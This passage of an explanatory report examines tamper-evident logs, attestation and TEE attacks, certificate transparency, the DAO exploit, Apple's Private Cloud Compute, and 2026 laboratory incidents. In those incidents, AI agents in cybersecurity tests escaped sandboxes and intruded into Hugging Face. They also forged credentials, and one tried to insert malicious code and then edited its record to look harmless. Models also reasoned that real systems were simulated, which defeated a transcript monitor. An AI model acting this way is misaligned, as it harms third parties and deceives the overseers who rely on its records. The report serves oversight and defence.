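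Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000, mostly on second-hand parts. They needed physical access to the server and control of its operating system. The attack takes three minutes according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), and about 15 minutes according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

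*StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) showed that a malicious host can use software alone to change how a protected program runs on AMD processors, which hardware isolation is supposed to prevent. The attack relies on hyperthreading, a feature that lets one processor core run two threads. From one thread, the host can shift the stack pointer of a confidential virtual machine running on the other. The stack pointer marks where a program keeps its current variables and the address it will return to, so shifting it can make the program skip a check or continue in the wrong place.

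Researchers demonstrated four complete attacks, including a login without the correct password and the recovery of a 2,048-bit RSA key from one faulty signature. A stolen signing key would let the operator forge an agent's receipts without tampering with any log software. The attacks did not require reading the virtual machine's memory, so stronger memory encryption would not have prevented them.

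AMD's TEE relies on a small separate security processor, which sets up a table of who may access each page of memory. The protection assumes that the processor's changes to memory take effect. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed that malicious motherboard firmware could make the processor's table entries disappear on their way to memory, while the machine still reported that the protection was active. The host could then read and write a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports. The reported success rate is 100 percent (Tom's Hardware, *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*).

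Hardware isolation assumes that every part of the chip sees the same memory. Processors keep recent data in fast caches and copy it to main memory later. In *STALEUS*, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) found that a malicious host could make AMD's security processor ignore the caches, so that it worked with outdated data while the main cores used newer data. They used this mismatch to turn on debugging in a virtual machine that had already passed attestation, which gave them full access to its memory. They also biased its operating system's random numbers, which programs use to create cryptographic keys. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes a related attack that makes the same security processor write values the attacker chose.

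AMD published advisories for the three software attacks in the table: *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* for StackWarp, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) for Fabricked, and *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* for Staleus. Their severity scores are on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Attack and publication | Access needed | Reported success | Manufacturer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
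| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Physical access, control of the operating system and under $1,000 of equipment | Forged reports with the highest trust status; no rate given | Intel and AMD consider it out of scope |
| StackWarp, January 2026 | Control of the hypervisor, with hyperthreading on | Four complete attacks; no overall rate given | Severity 3.2 or 4.6, depending on the scale; update from July 2025 |
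| Fabricked, April 2026 | Control of the hypervisor and motherboard firmware | 100% | Severity 5.9; fixes from November 2025 |
| Staleus, June 2026 | Control of the hypervisor | 100% | Severity 4.0; fixes from November 2025 |

These scores are low partly because the attacker needs administrator rights on the host. That is a good reason to lower the score for most software, where an administrator can do great damage anyway, but not for a TEE, which customers pay for to protect them from the host's administrator. AMD also scored Fabricked and Staleus as causing no loss of confidentiality, although the researchers gained the ability to read protected memory.

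AMD and the researchers disagree about how difficult the Staleus attack is to carry out. AMD says a practical attack needs precise timing. The researchers report that it always succeeded, and their project page, *Staleus* (2026), lists hypervisor privileges as the only requirement. The researchers support their claim with measurements and have published their code, so others can test it.

### Patches and the time before them

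Manufacturers can repair many faults that attackers exploit through software. Attestation reports include the firmware version, so a customer can check it against AMD's list of patched versions and refuse to send keys to a machine with an older one. In CISPA's *StackWarp*, a press release from the research centre behind that attack, Ruiyi Zhang also recommends temporarily turning off hyperthreading for virtual machines with especially high integrity requirements.

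Patches do not protect data that an attacker has already read. Zhang and colleagues told AMD about StackWarp on 24 March 2025, and AMD released a processor update on 14 July, 112 days later. Until then, attestation reports from vulnerable machines verified correctly. AMD sent server manufacturers fixes for Fabricked about three months after the researchers reported it, and the manufacturers then had to pass them on to data centres.

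Checking the version number can also fail. AMD processors derive the key that signs their reports from a secret seed and the firmware version, so that an unpatched machine cannot sign as a patched one. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract this seed from AMD's third-generation server processors using only software. Anyone with the seed can compute the key for a newer version, so a report from that machine no longer proves that the owner installed the update.

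The weakness TEE.fail exploits is harder to fix. Chuang and colleagues write that, according to Intel, no update to existing processors can change how they encrypt memory. The weakness will therefore remain until owners replace the hardware.

### Guards and the limits of the vendors' promises

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because its published threat model excludes physical attacks. Intel takes the same position. Neither company promised protection against such attacks, and no processor can resist every attack by someone with unlimited time and laboratory equipment.

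The boundary is less clear in practice. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announces mitigations for another attack that required physical access, although the attack "falls outside the SEV-SNP threat model". Gu and colleagues describe a threat model for NVIDIA's GPUs in which the adversary may have physical access to the host and its memory. It excludes only more sophisticated attacks, such as opening the chip's package. But NVIDIA's protection works only together with a processor's TEE, so the processor's exclusions also apply to a customer who relies on the GPU.

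AMD also excludes some software attacks. In *SNPeek*, AMD says that the side channels in a toolkit for confidential virtual machines are already known and out of scope. A side channel reveals secrets indirectly, for instance through how long a computation takes. A buyer therefore needs to read the exclusions as carefully as the protections.

The usual defence against physical attacks is physical security, which is a real obstacle but does not rely on cryptography. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes the armed guards, biometric checks and surveillance at Google's data centres, and argues that a random attacker could not walk in and attach a device to a server. An insider attack would need several people and might leave traces.

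Guards protect against outsiders, but they work for whoever runs the building. If an AI company owns the data centre and wants to deceive a regulator about which model it runs, its own guards won't stop it, and it can easily afford $1,000 of equipment. If it rents servers from an independent cloud provider, its staff may never get near the machines. The customer or regulator then has to trust the provider not to collude with the company, much as the users of a transparency log have to trust its witnesses.

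The customer also needs evidence that the machine is in the provider's building. The same post compares what the large providers offered when its author wrote it:

- Microsoft's Azure signs a statement that the virtual machine runs in its cloud, but Intel's measurement covers a layer of Microsoft's software rather than the customer's operating system.
- Amazon's Nitro combines the software measurement and Amazon's endorsement in one signed document. It offers no hardware protection against an Amazon insider with physical access.
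- Google provided standard Intel attestation without a signed statement of location, though it was reportedly working on one.

Intel has published a way for any operator to sign for the processors in its custody. Chuang and colleagues add that customers could accept only specific processors they know are in secure places. A forged report from another machine would then fail the check, although an insider in the secure building could still cheat. Governments can also compel a provider to cooperate secretly, and guards don't protect against such an order because it requires no physical attack.

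The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI notes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, but still finds "significant defence-in-depth" because it makes an attack from the host more difficult. This is a reasonable view for a hospital that wants to keep a cloud provider's staff from casually reading patient data.

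Attestation is harder to use for proving compliance with AI rules, because the party with the strongest motive to forge a report may also own the machine. Mickens and colleagues therefore want inspectors to visit data centres in person, as they do under nuclear treaties, and to look for added hardware and damaged seals. Attestation could reduce the number of visits, but it cannot replace them while anyone who owns a server can forge a report cheaply.

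The software attacks also matter if the adversary is an AI agent. They require no physical access, so an agent that obtained administrator rights on a host could in principle use them against a recorder in a TEE on the same machine. A recorder on separate hardware, under separate administrators, would be out of reach unless the agent broke into that machine too.

### 1024-bit RSA and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

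The certificates and signatures in an attestation report also depend on mathematical assumptions. Two results from autumn 2026 changed what cryptographers can assume, but neither breaks the algorithms most current ledgers use.

RSA is secure only if nobody can feasibly factor a large number into its two prime factors. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in the old 1024-bit version within weeks. Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026) reports that one lets an attacker bypass older protections on digital signatures and the other concerns factoring 1024-bit keys in bulk. An attacker who can share work among many keys needs less work per key.

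Old devices, archived documents and some mail servers still rely on 1024-bit keys. If a firm's mail server signs outgoing messages with such a key, the signature on the email with contract.pdf is now weaker evidence of who sent it. Browsers stopped accepting website certificates with 1024-bit keys about a decade ago, and current systems mostly use at least 2048 bits. By the usual estimates, breaking a 1024-bit key takes around 2⁸⁰ steps and breaking a 2048-bit key takes around 2¹¹², about four billion times as many. StackWarp recovered a 2048-bit key without factoring, by making the processor miscalculate a signature and deriving the key from the faulty result.

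The other result concerns 3-SAT, the standard logic problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted this with an algorithm that takes 2^(o(n)) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the proof came with a machine-checked version and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

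The refutation need not make SHA-256 easier to invert, even though "find an input with this SHA-256 hash" can be written as a 3-SAT problem. The number of variables in that problem depends on all the intermediate steps of the hash function, not only on the 256 bits of its output, and a typical translation has roughly 100,000. Even an algorithm that needed only 2^√n steps for n variables, far fewer than the refutation requires, would take about 2³¹⁶ steps. Guessing inputs takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, so it would be faster.

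The refutation limits future designs, because a function cannot be exponentially hard to invert as its input grows if its number of basic operations is only proportional to the input's length. The refutation leaves open whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

| Cryptography in use | Effect of the RSA findings | Effect of the refutation |
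|---|---|---|
| 1024-bit RSA signatures and encryption | Weaker; owners should replace the keys | None directly, since faster methods for factoring already existed |
| RSA with 2,048 bits or more | No known break | None directly |
| Elliptic-curve signatures, which attestation reports and most blockchains use | None | No known attack |
| SHA-256 in hash chains and Merkle trees | None | No known attack |
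| AES encryption of files and memory | None | No known attack |
| Lattice-based encryption, including FHE | None | No known attack; some theorems about related, more exact lattice problems lose their support |

The larger change is that decades of failed human attempts are weaker evidence that a problem is hard, now that AI can also search for attacks. No one has proved that factoring, elliptic-curve problems or lattice problems are hard. Cryptographers trust them mainly because many capable people have tried to solve them and failed. The Exponential Time Hypothesis had similar support until an AI system refuted it, though this doesn't show that elliptic curves will be broken next.

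### Ledgers that have to last for decades

Suppose a firm signs its agents' logs with an elliptic-curve key in 2026, and in 2045 somebody finds a fast way to break such keys. From then on, anyone with that method can forge a valid signature on a log entry dated 2026, so a signature alone is no longer enough to tell a genuine entry from a forged one.

If independent parties have held copies of the log's hashes since 2026, those copies will still expose a forged entry. This is a good reason to deposit hashes early, even if nobody currently doubts the signatures.

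Hash functions can weaken too, so a ledger stays immutable only if its keeper renews its proofs before that happens. The keeper has to hash all the old records together with their old proofs, using a newer function, and have independent witnesses date the result. The new hash must cover the documents themselves. If it covers only the old hashes, someone who later learns to construct a second document with the same old hash can substitute it for the original. Firms that put only hashes on a blockchain therefore need to keep the original files and repeat the procedure before the hash function in use weakens.

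Quantum computers are another reason to plan for replacement. A large one could break RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, though it would weaken hash functions much less. NIST, the US standards institute, has proposed to disallow these signatures after 2035 and has standardised replacements. One of them relies only on the security of hash functions. That scheme produces longer signatures, but a ledger that already depends on a hash function could use it without any further mathematical assumption.

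Encrypted entries are harder to protect because nobody can recall copies that have already been downloaded. In Figuera's design, services publish encrypted receipts in a public log, so anyone can download them now and keep them in case they can later be decrypted. Re-encrypting the log with a stronger method would protect only copies made afterwards. If a receipt must stay confidential for 30 years, the service should keep its contents off the public log and publish only a hash computed from the contents and a long random number. The random number prevents anyone from recovering a recipient's address by hashing likely guesses.

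## Deployed systems: certificate logs, smart contracts, private AI clouds and laboratory sandboxes

Browsers have relied on Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, for more than ten years. It therefore provides the best evidence of how tamper-evident logs perform in practice, including when the people who should read them fail to do so.

### The DigiNotar break-in

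A website certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular site. Browsers trust many organisations, called certificate authorities, to sign these statements. Before public certificate logs existed, an attacker who controlled any one authority could impersonate almost any website, and the site's owner had no reliable way to find out.

In 2011, an intruder did this through DigiNotar, a Dutch authority. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), in *Black Tulip*, reconstructed the attack for DigiNotar and the Dutch government:

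- 17 June: the intruder enters DigiNotar's outer network.
- 1 July: the intruder reaches the part of the network that contains the certificate servers.
- 10 July: the intruder issues the first rogue certificate.
- 19 July: DigiNotar detects the breach. It revokes the rogue certificates it knows about and soon believes it has contained the problem.
- 28 August: somebody publishes a rogue certificate for google.com that DigiNotar had not revoked.

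By then, attackers had used the google.com certificate for weeks to intercept traffic meant for Google. The investigators counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95 percent of them in Iran, though this is only a rough guide to the number of people affected. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, adds that DigiNotar did not immediately tell its customers or the authorities, and that the attack led to its bankruptcy.

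The attack did not break any cryptography. DigiNotar kept its private keys in a hardware module, and staff activated them with smartcards. While a key was active, the intruder could make the module sign a certificate without extracting the key. The rogue certificates therefore had genuine signatures, and browsers accepted them.

DigiNotar also kept logs, but generally on the same servers that the intruder controlled. Investigators found evidence that the logs had been tampered with and concluded that they could infer nothing from the absence of suspicious entries. They identified 531 rogue certificates, but there may have been more, because they also found serial numbers that matched nothing in DigiNotar's official records. Since nobody could tell which certificates were genuine, industry standards required DigiNotar to revoke every certificate from the affected authorities.

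### Why browsers refuse unlogged certificates

The DigiNotar attack prompted the creation of Certificate Transparency, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Several independent organisations run public logs. A certificate authority submits each certificate to these logs and receives signed timestamps, and many browsers reject a certificate that lacks timestamps from at least two logs. Website owners can search the logs for certificates issued in their name.

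Browsers that require certificates to be logged refuse a rogue certificate for google.com unless it is in the logs, where Google can see it. The logs do not stop an authority from issuing the certificate, and an attacker may still be able to use it until somebody notices and browsers block it.

In September 2015, Thawte, a brand of the security company Symantec, issued a pre-certificate (the version an authority submits for logging) for google.com without Google's permission. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015), published four days later, reports that Google discovered it through the certificate logs. Chrome had required logging since January 2015 for Extended Validation certificates, which involve stricter identity checks, and it extended the requirement to all new certificates in 2018.

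### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

A more recent case shows how much the system depends on people checking the logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued 12 unauthorized certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public Cloudflare service that translates website names into network addresses. Fina said it had issued them for internal testing. It submitted them to the public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, more than 18 months after the first was issued.

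Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice, because it operates a certificate log and runs a monitoring service that warns customers about certificates issued in their names. But the service did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. It also filtered too little to keep up with the number of legitimate certificates Cloudflare receives, and the alerts were so noisy that Cloudflare had not turned them on for all of its own domains.

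Outsiders found the certificates instead. Cloudflare misjudged two private reports and began its investigation after a report on a public mailing list. Zhang (2025) publicly warned the same day in *Incident Report* that three of the certificates were still valid. Microsoft, whose software trusted Fina by default, began blocking the certificates about nine hours after Cloudflare notified it.

Cloudflare calls the detection lucky. Most software that connects to services like 1.1.1.1 does not require certificates to be logged, so it would have accepted Fina's certificates even if Fina had not logged them. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them. Fina says it destroyed the private keys, but Cloudflare cannot verify this.

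### Which of these conditions AI agents meet

| What makes certificate logs work | Website certificates | Actions of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody refuses whatever is not in the log | Browsers reject certificates without proof of logging | Mail servers and banks generally accept requests without such proof |
| Outsiders can read the entries | Certificates are public anyway | Emails and payments are usually confidential |
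| Some reader can recognise a false or unauthorised entry | Website owners know which certificates they requested | The agent's owner was usually absent |
| Stopping later use limits the harm | Browsers can block a certificate that attackers would otherwise reuse | One email can do all the harm at once |
| Somebody can punish a dishonest party | Browser makers can stop trusting an authority | Each service can block an agent, but no central body can |

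Agents mostly do not meet these conditions at present, and the first would be hard to meet. A few browser makers could require every certificate authority to log its certificates because almost everyone uses their browsers. No comparable group decides which emails and payments the world's services accept. Figuera's receipts, which would need those services to take part, had no users in 2026.

The number of entries to review would also be a bigger problem for a log of an AI agent's actions. Cloudflare struggled to review the certificates issued for its own names, and a busy agent can take more actions in a day than the number of certificates a website requests in years.

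An agent's software suits a public log better than its actions do. A software release is a fixed file that many people use, its developer can publish it without exposing any customer's data, and researchers can examine it before or after it goes into use. Apple has built a private AI service on this idea.

### The DAO and its reversal

Certificate logs only record statements, but some blockchains also store and run programs, called smart contracts. Every computer that maintains the blockchain runs the program and must arrive at the same result. A smart contract can hold money and pay it out without anyone's approval.

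The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. In spring 2016, it raised about 12 million ether (Ethereum's currency), then worth around $150 million. Members were to vote on which projects to finance. The fund's terms gave the code precedence over any description of it in ordinary language.

On 17 June 2016, an attacker began to drain the fund and took about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50 million to $60 million at the time. The contract had a flaw in the order of its steps: it paid a departing member before it reduced the member's balance. For a member with 10 ether, the attack worked like this:

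1. The member's own contract asks the DAO for a withdrawal.
2. The DAO checks the balance, finds 10 ether and sends 10.
3. The payment triggers code in the member's contract, which immediately asks for another withdrawal.
4. The DAO has not yet updated the balance, so it finds 10 ether again and sends another 10.
5. After 20 rounds, the member has received 200 ether. Only then does the DAO set the balance to zero.

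The ledger worked correctly throughout. The computers agreed on every step, the signatures were valid, and anyone could watch the transfers as they happened. The record was intact, complete and true, but the fund still lost almost a third of its money. In an anonymous letter, someone claiming to be the attacker argued that the ether was a legitimate reward because the code allowed the withdrawals.

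Immutability made the damage harder to limit, since nobody could correct the contract or cancel a transfer. Another rule in the code helped the investors by holding withdrawn ether in a new contract for several weeks before anybody could spend it. Meanwhile, volunteers used the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether out of other attackers' reach.

On 20 July, Ethereum's developers released a change to the rules, called a hard fork, and most participants adopted it. The change moved the fund's ether, including the attacker's share, to a contract from which the investors could reclaim it. A minority continued under the old rules, and their version of the ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, left the attacker in control of the stolen ether.

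After the fork, both versions of the ledger still contain the attacker's transactions, but participants on the main version overrode the effect of the theft. An immutable ledger therefore protects an outcome only as long as enough participants accept that outcome. This override gave the investors their money back, but a majority could use the same power to reverse a legitimate payment.

A smart contract that caps an AI agent's spending at $1,000 a day can enforce the cap even if someone hijacks the agent, provided the agent has no other source of money. If the contract is permanent, nobody can remove the cap or fix a mistake in the contract. Many developers therefore give an administrator a key to pause or replace the contract, but the cap is then only as secure as that key and the person who holds it.

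### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. It combines attestation with a public log of software releases. In the design that Apple published, a request goes through these steps:

1. Apple adds a hash of each software release for its servers to an append-only public log.
2. When a server starts, its hardware measures the software. The server can then sign an attestation with a key that Apple has certified.
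3. The user's phone receives attestations from a group of servers and checks that their software is in the log.
4. The phone encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it. It refuses to send data to a server whose software is not in the log.
5. A relay run by another company passes the request on, which hides the user's internet address from Apple.
6. The server processes the request, returns the answer and deletes the data.

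The phone makes logging compulsory by refusing to send data to servers whose software is not in the log, much as browsers enforce Certificate Transparency by rejecting unlogged certificates. Independent researchers can read the log and inspect the software. Apple publishes the server software, tools for running it on an ordinary Mac, and the source code of some components, and has offered up to $1 million for reports of serious flaws.

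Apple's promise to users is about privacy. Apple says it uses their data only to answer the request, keeps none of it afterwards, and gives no employee a way to read it, even administrators dealing with an outage. The servers have no remote login, and only certain predefined logs and measurements can leave them. The relay also makes it hard for an attacker to direct a particular person's requests to a compromised server, because it hides the sender's identity from the system.

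This is much stronger than a written privacy policy, but users still have to trust Apple, which designs the chips, certifies their keys, writes the software and runs the log. If Apple certified a key for a modified server, that server could falsely attest that it was running software from the log. Apple says that several of its teams check the hardware before certifying it and that an outside observer monitors the process, but users can't repeat that check from their phones. The log also cannot show that a release is free of flaws, so someone has to look for them in the published software.

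None of these measures concerns what the model does. In January 2025, Apple suspended its AI summaries of news notifications after they produced false headlines, including one that appeared under the BBC's name. Running the model on a perfectly attested server would not have made the summaries more accurate.

Strong privacy can make harmful behaviour harder to investigate. If the operator cannot read requests or answers and the server deletes them, there is no transcript to examine. The operator could put a safety filter into the attested software, and researchers could confirm that it was running, but they would have to test it on their own examples rather than on real conversations. To make later review possible, an agent in such a cloud would need to give its owner an encrypted record before the server deleted its copy.

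### Laboratory sandboxes in 2026

AI laboratories usually keep much fuller records of their own tests. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that models in cybersecurity tests had taken unauthorised actions against real systems. The testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

OpenAI's isolation failed because of software flaws, and Anthropic's because of a configuration error that left internet access open. AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, so its models did not escape from a sandbox, but it had not expected them to target real people and organisations.

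| Tests | First known unauthorised access or action | When the tester recognised the problem | What revealed it to the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Internet access on 26 May, intrusion into Hugging Face in July | 19 to 20 July | A security alert about unusual use of credentials |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April | 23 to 24 July | A review of stored transcripts |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | A search of transcripts that the first review had missed |
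| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | General network monitoring |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that one of the company's teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who responded to a related outage in early July did not know how significant what the team had seen was. After they had the affected system rebuilt, the tests resumed, and the agents escaped again within days.

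Hugging Face, the AI platform they attacked, discovered the intrusion from its own records and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alert. The company used language models to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attackers' commands, so it ran a model with downloadable weights on its own machines.

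OpenAI did not control these records, so they served as a log kept by a second writer. They showed Hugging Face what the attacker had done, but not whose model was responsible. OpenAI made that connection on 20 July. The fourth email in Zhao's example leaves the same gap.

The agents also obtained a signing key on 13 July and used it to forge administrator credentials. Unusual activity, not a failed signature check, triggered OpenAI's alert six days later.

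Attestation would probably not have prevented the escape either. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated", and the company later said it had tested and validated the sandbox. An attestation report could have confirmed that the intended software was running, but the flaws were in that software.

OpenAI had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it had not run them on these tests. It estimates that its monitoring as of late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

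### Transcripts that nobody had read

Anthropic's incidents went undetected for longer. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to examine 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found three incidents within two days, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The oldest dated from April. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

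The records were therefore good enough to reveal the incidents once somebody looked. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it monitored some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, so a random 1 percent sample would have had only about a 6 percent chance of including any of those six.

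Even the full review was incomplete, because Anthropic had left out a group of transcripts without realising that those tests also had internet access. In August, while gathering material for outside investigators, it discovered the omission and found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a first scan to select 9.2 million for its model Claude to read. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

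The transcripts were also a poor guide to why the models acted as they did. The models repeatedly wrote in their reasoning that the real systems were part of a simulation, and in July Anthropic reported that they had mostly believed this. Anthropic later withdrew this explanation as too strong. Its researchers restarted one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points in the original run and gave it clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

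One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads stored transcripts, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the same reasoning in the model's explanations led it to conclude that no real harm was occurring. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

AISI responded fastest, with staff ending its tests of AI agents within roughly an hour of an alert. The alert came from general network monitoring rather than from any system designed to watch the agents. AISI's *Incident Report* found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, all within about three days. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, then edited its earlier activity to look harmless when somebody questioned the proposal. The project's human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

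Tamper-evident logs would help expose edits like these if they captured the original version first. But in all of these incidents, the delay came mainly from people not reading the records or not passing on what they had read. The changes the companies have since made mostly address this problem. Anthropic built a classifier that can block an action before it runs, end the task and alert a person. OpenAI now requires its reasoning monitors for all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

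*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a similar, earlier step by OpenAI, which paused internal access to a long-running model that had taken unwanted actions. OpenAI restored limited access after it began monitoring whole runs rather than single steps.

### Logging law and draft standards

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will make logging compulsory for high-risk systems, but in July 2026 the EU postponed it. For the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as toys and lifts, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

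The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system once it is in use. Article 12 does not require a hash chain, a signature or a copy outside the operator's control, so a log that the operator can edit may satisfy it. Other articles require companies to keep the logs for at least six months. Anthropic's January incident came to light in August. A company that deleted its transcripts after six months would have lost the evidence of a similar incident by then.

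The Act's logging duty also leaves out many agents. Zhao notes that whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use. An agent that only summarises and emails documents for a firm may not qualify. Article 12 would usually not cover laboratory tests of unreleased models either.

Standards bodies are working on more detailed guidance, most of it still in draft in September 2026:

| Document | Status | Relevance to agent records |
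|---|---|---|
| AI Identity Management System (AIMS), from the IETF | Working-group draft | Requires tamper-evident audit records and says that a click in the agent's interface is not an authorisation by itself |
| NIST AI 300-1 | First public draft, July 2026 | Gives templates for documenting datasets and models, but leaves whole systems to future work |
| NIST AI 200-2 | First public draft, August 2026 | Covers evaluation and warns that benchmarks often measure proxies |
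| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft | Covers logging by AI systems |
| prEN 18229-1, a European standard | Awaiting approval | Covers logging as part of a framework for trustworthy AI |

AIMS is the most specific of the drafts available to Zhao, who could not get the ISO and European texts. An IETF working group has adopted AIMS, but it is unfinished and creates no legal duty.

AIMS also doesn't require logs to record the most important fact about the email to the journalist, which is who received it. The seven fields it requires in every audit record include the action the agent requested, but not details such as the recipient. A log could therefore meet the minimum with a tamper-evident entry showing that the agent sent an email, but not where it went. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, does ask developers to log such details.

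The NIST draft on documentation has a related gap. A company could describe its model thoroughly without mentioning the approval step that the model's requests must pass before they take effect. If somebody later removed that step, the model's documentation would still be accurate, but the agent could do much more harm.

Zhao recommends three additions. Documentation should identify the version of each control around the model, such as approval steps and execution rules. Approvals should cover the exact details of an action, and the log should include those details. For every type of consequential action, the operator should name a second system to log it, such as a mail gateway, and routinely compare its records with the agent's. Because a second log creates another store of sensitive data, Zhao would limit who can read it, how long the operator keeps it and which fields it contains. To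 check the rule about contract.pdf, the gateway would need to record the sender, recipient, time and a hash of the attachment, but not the text of the email.
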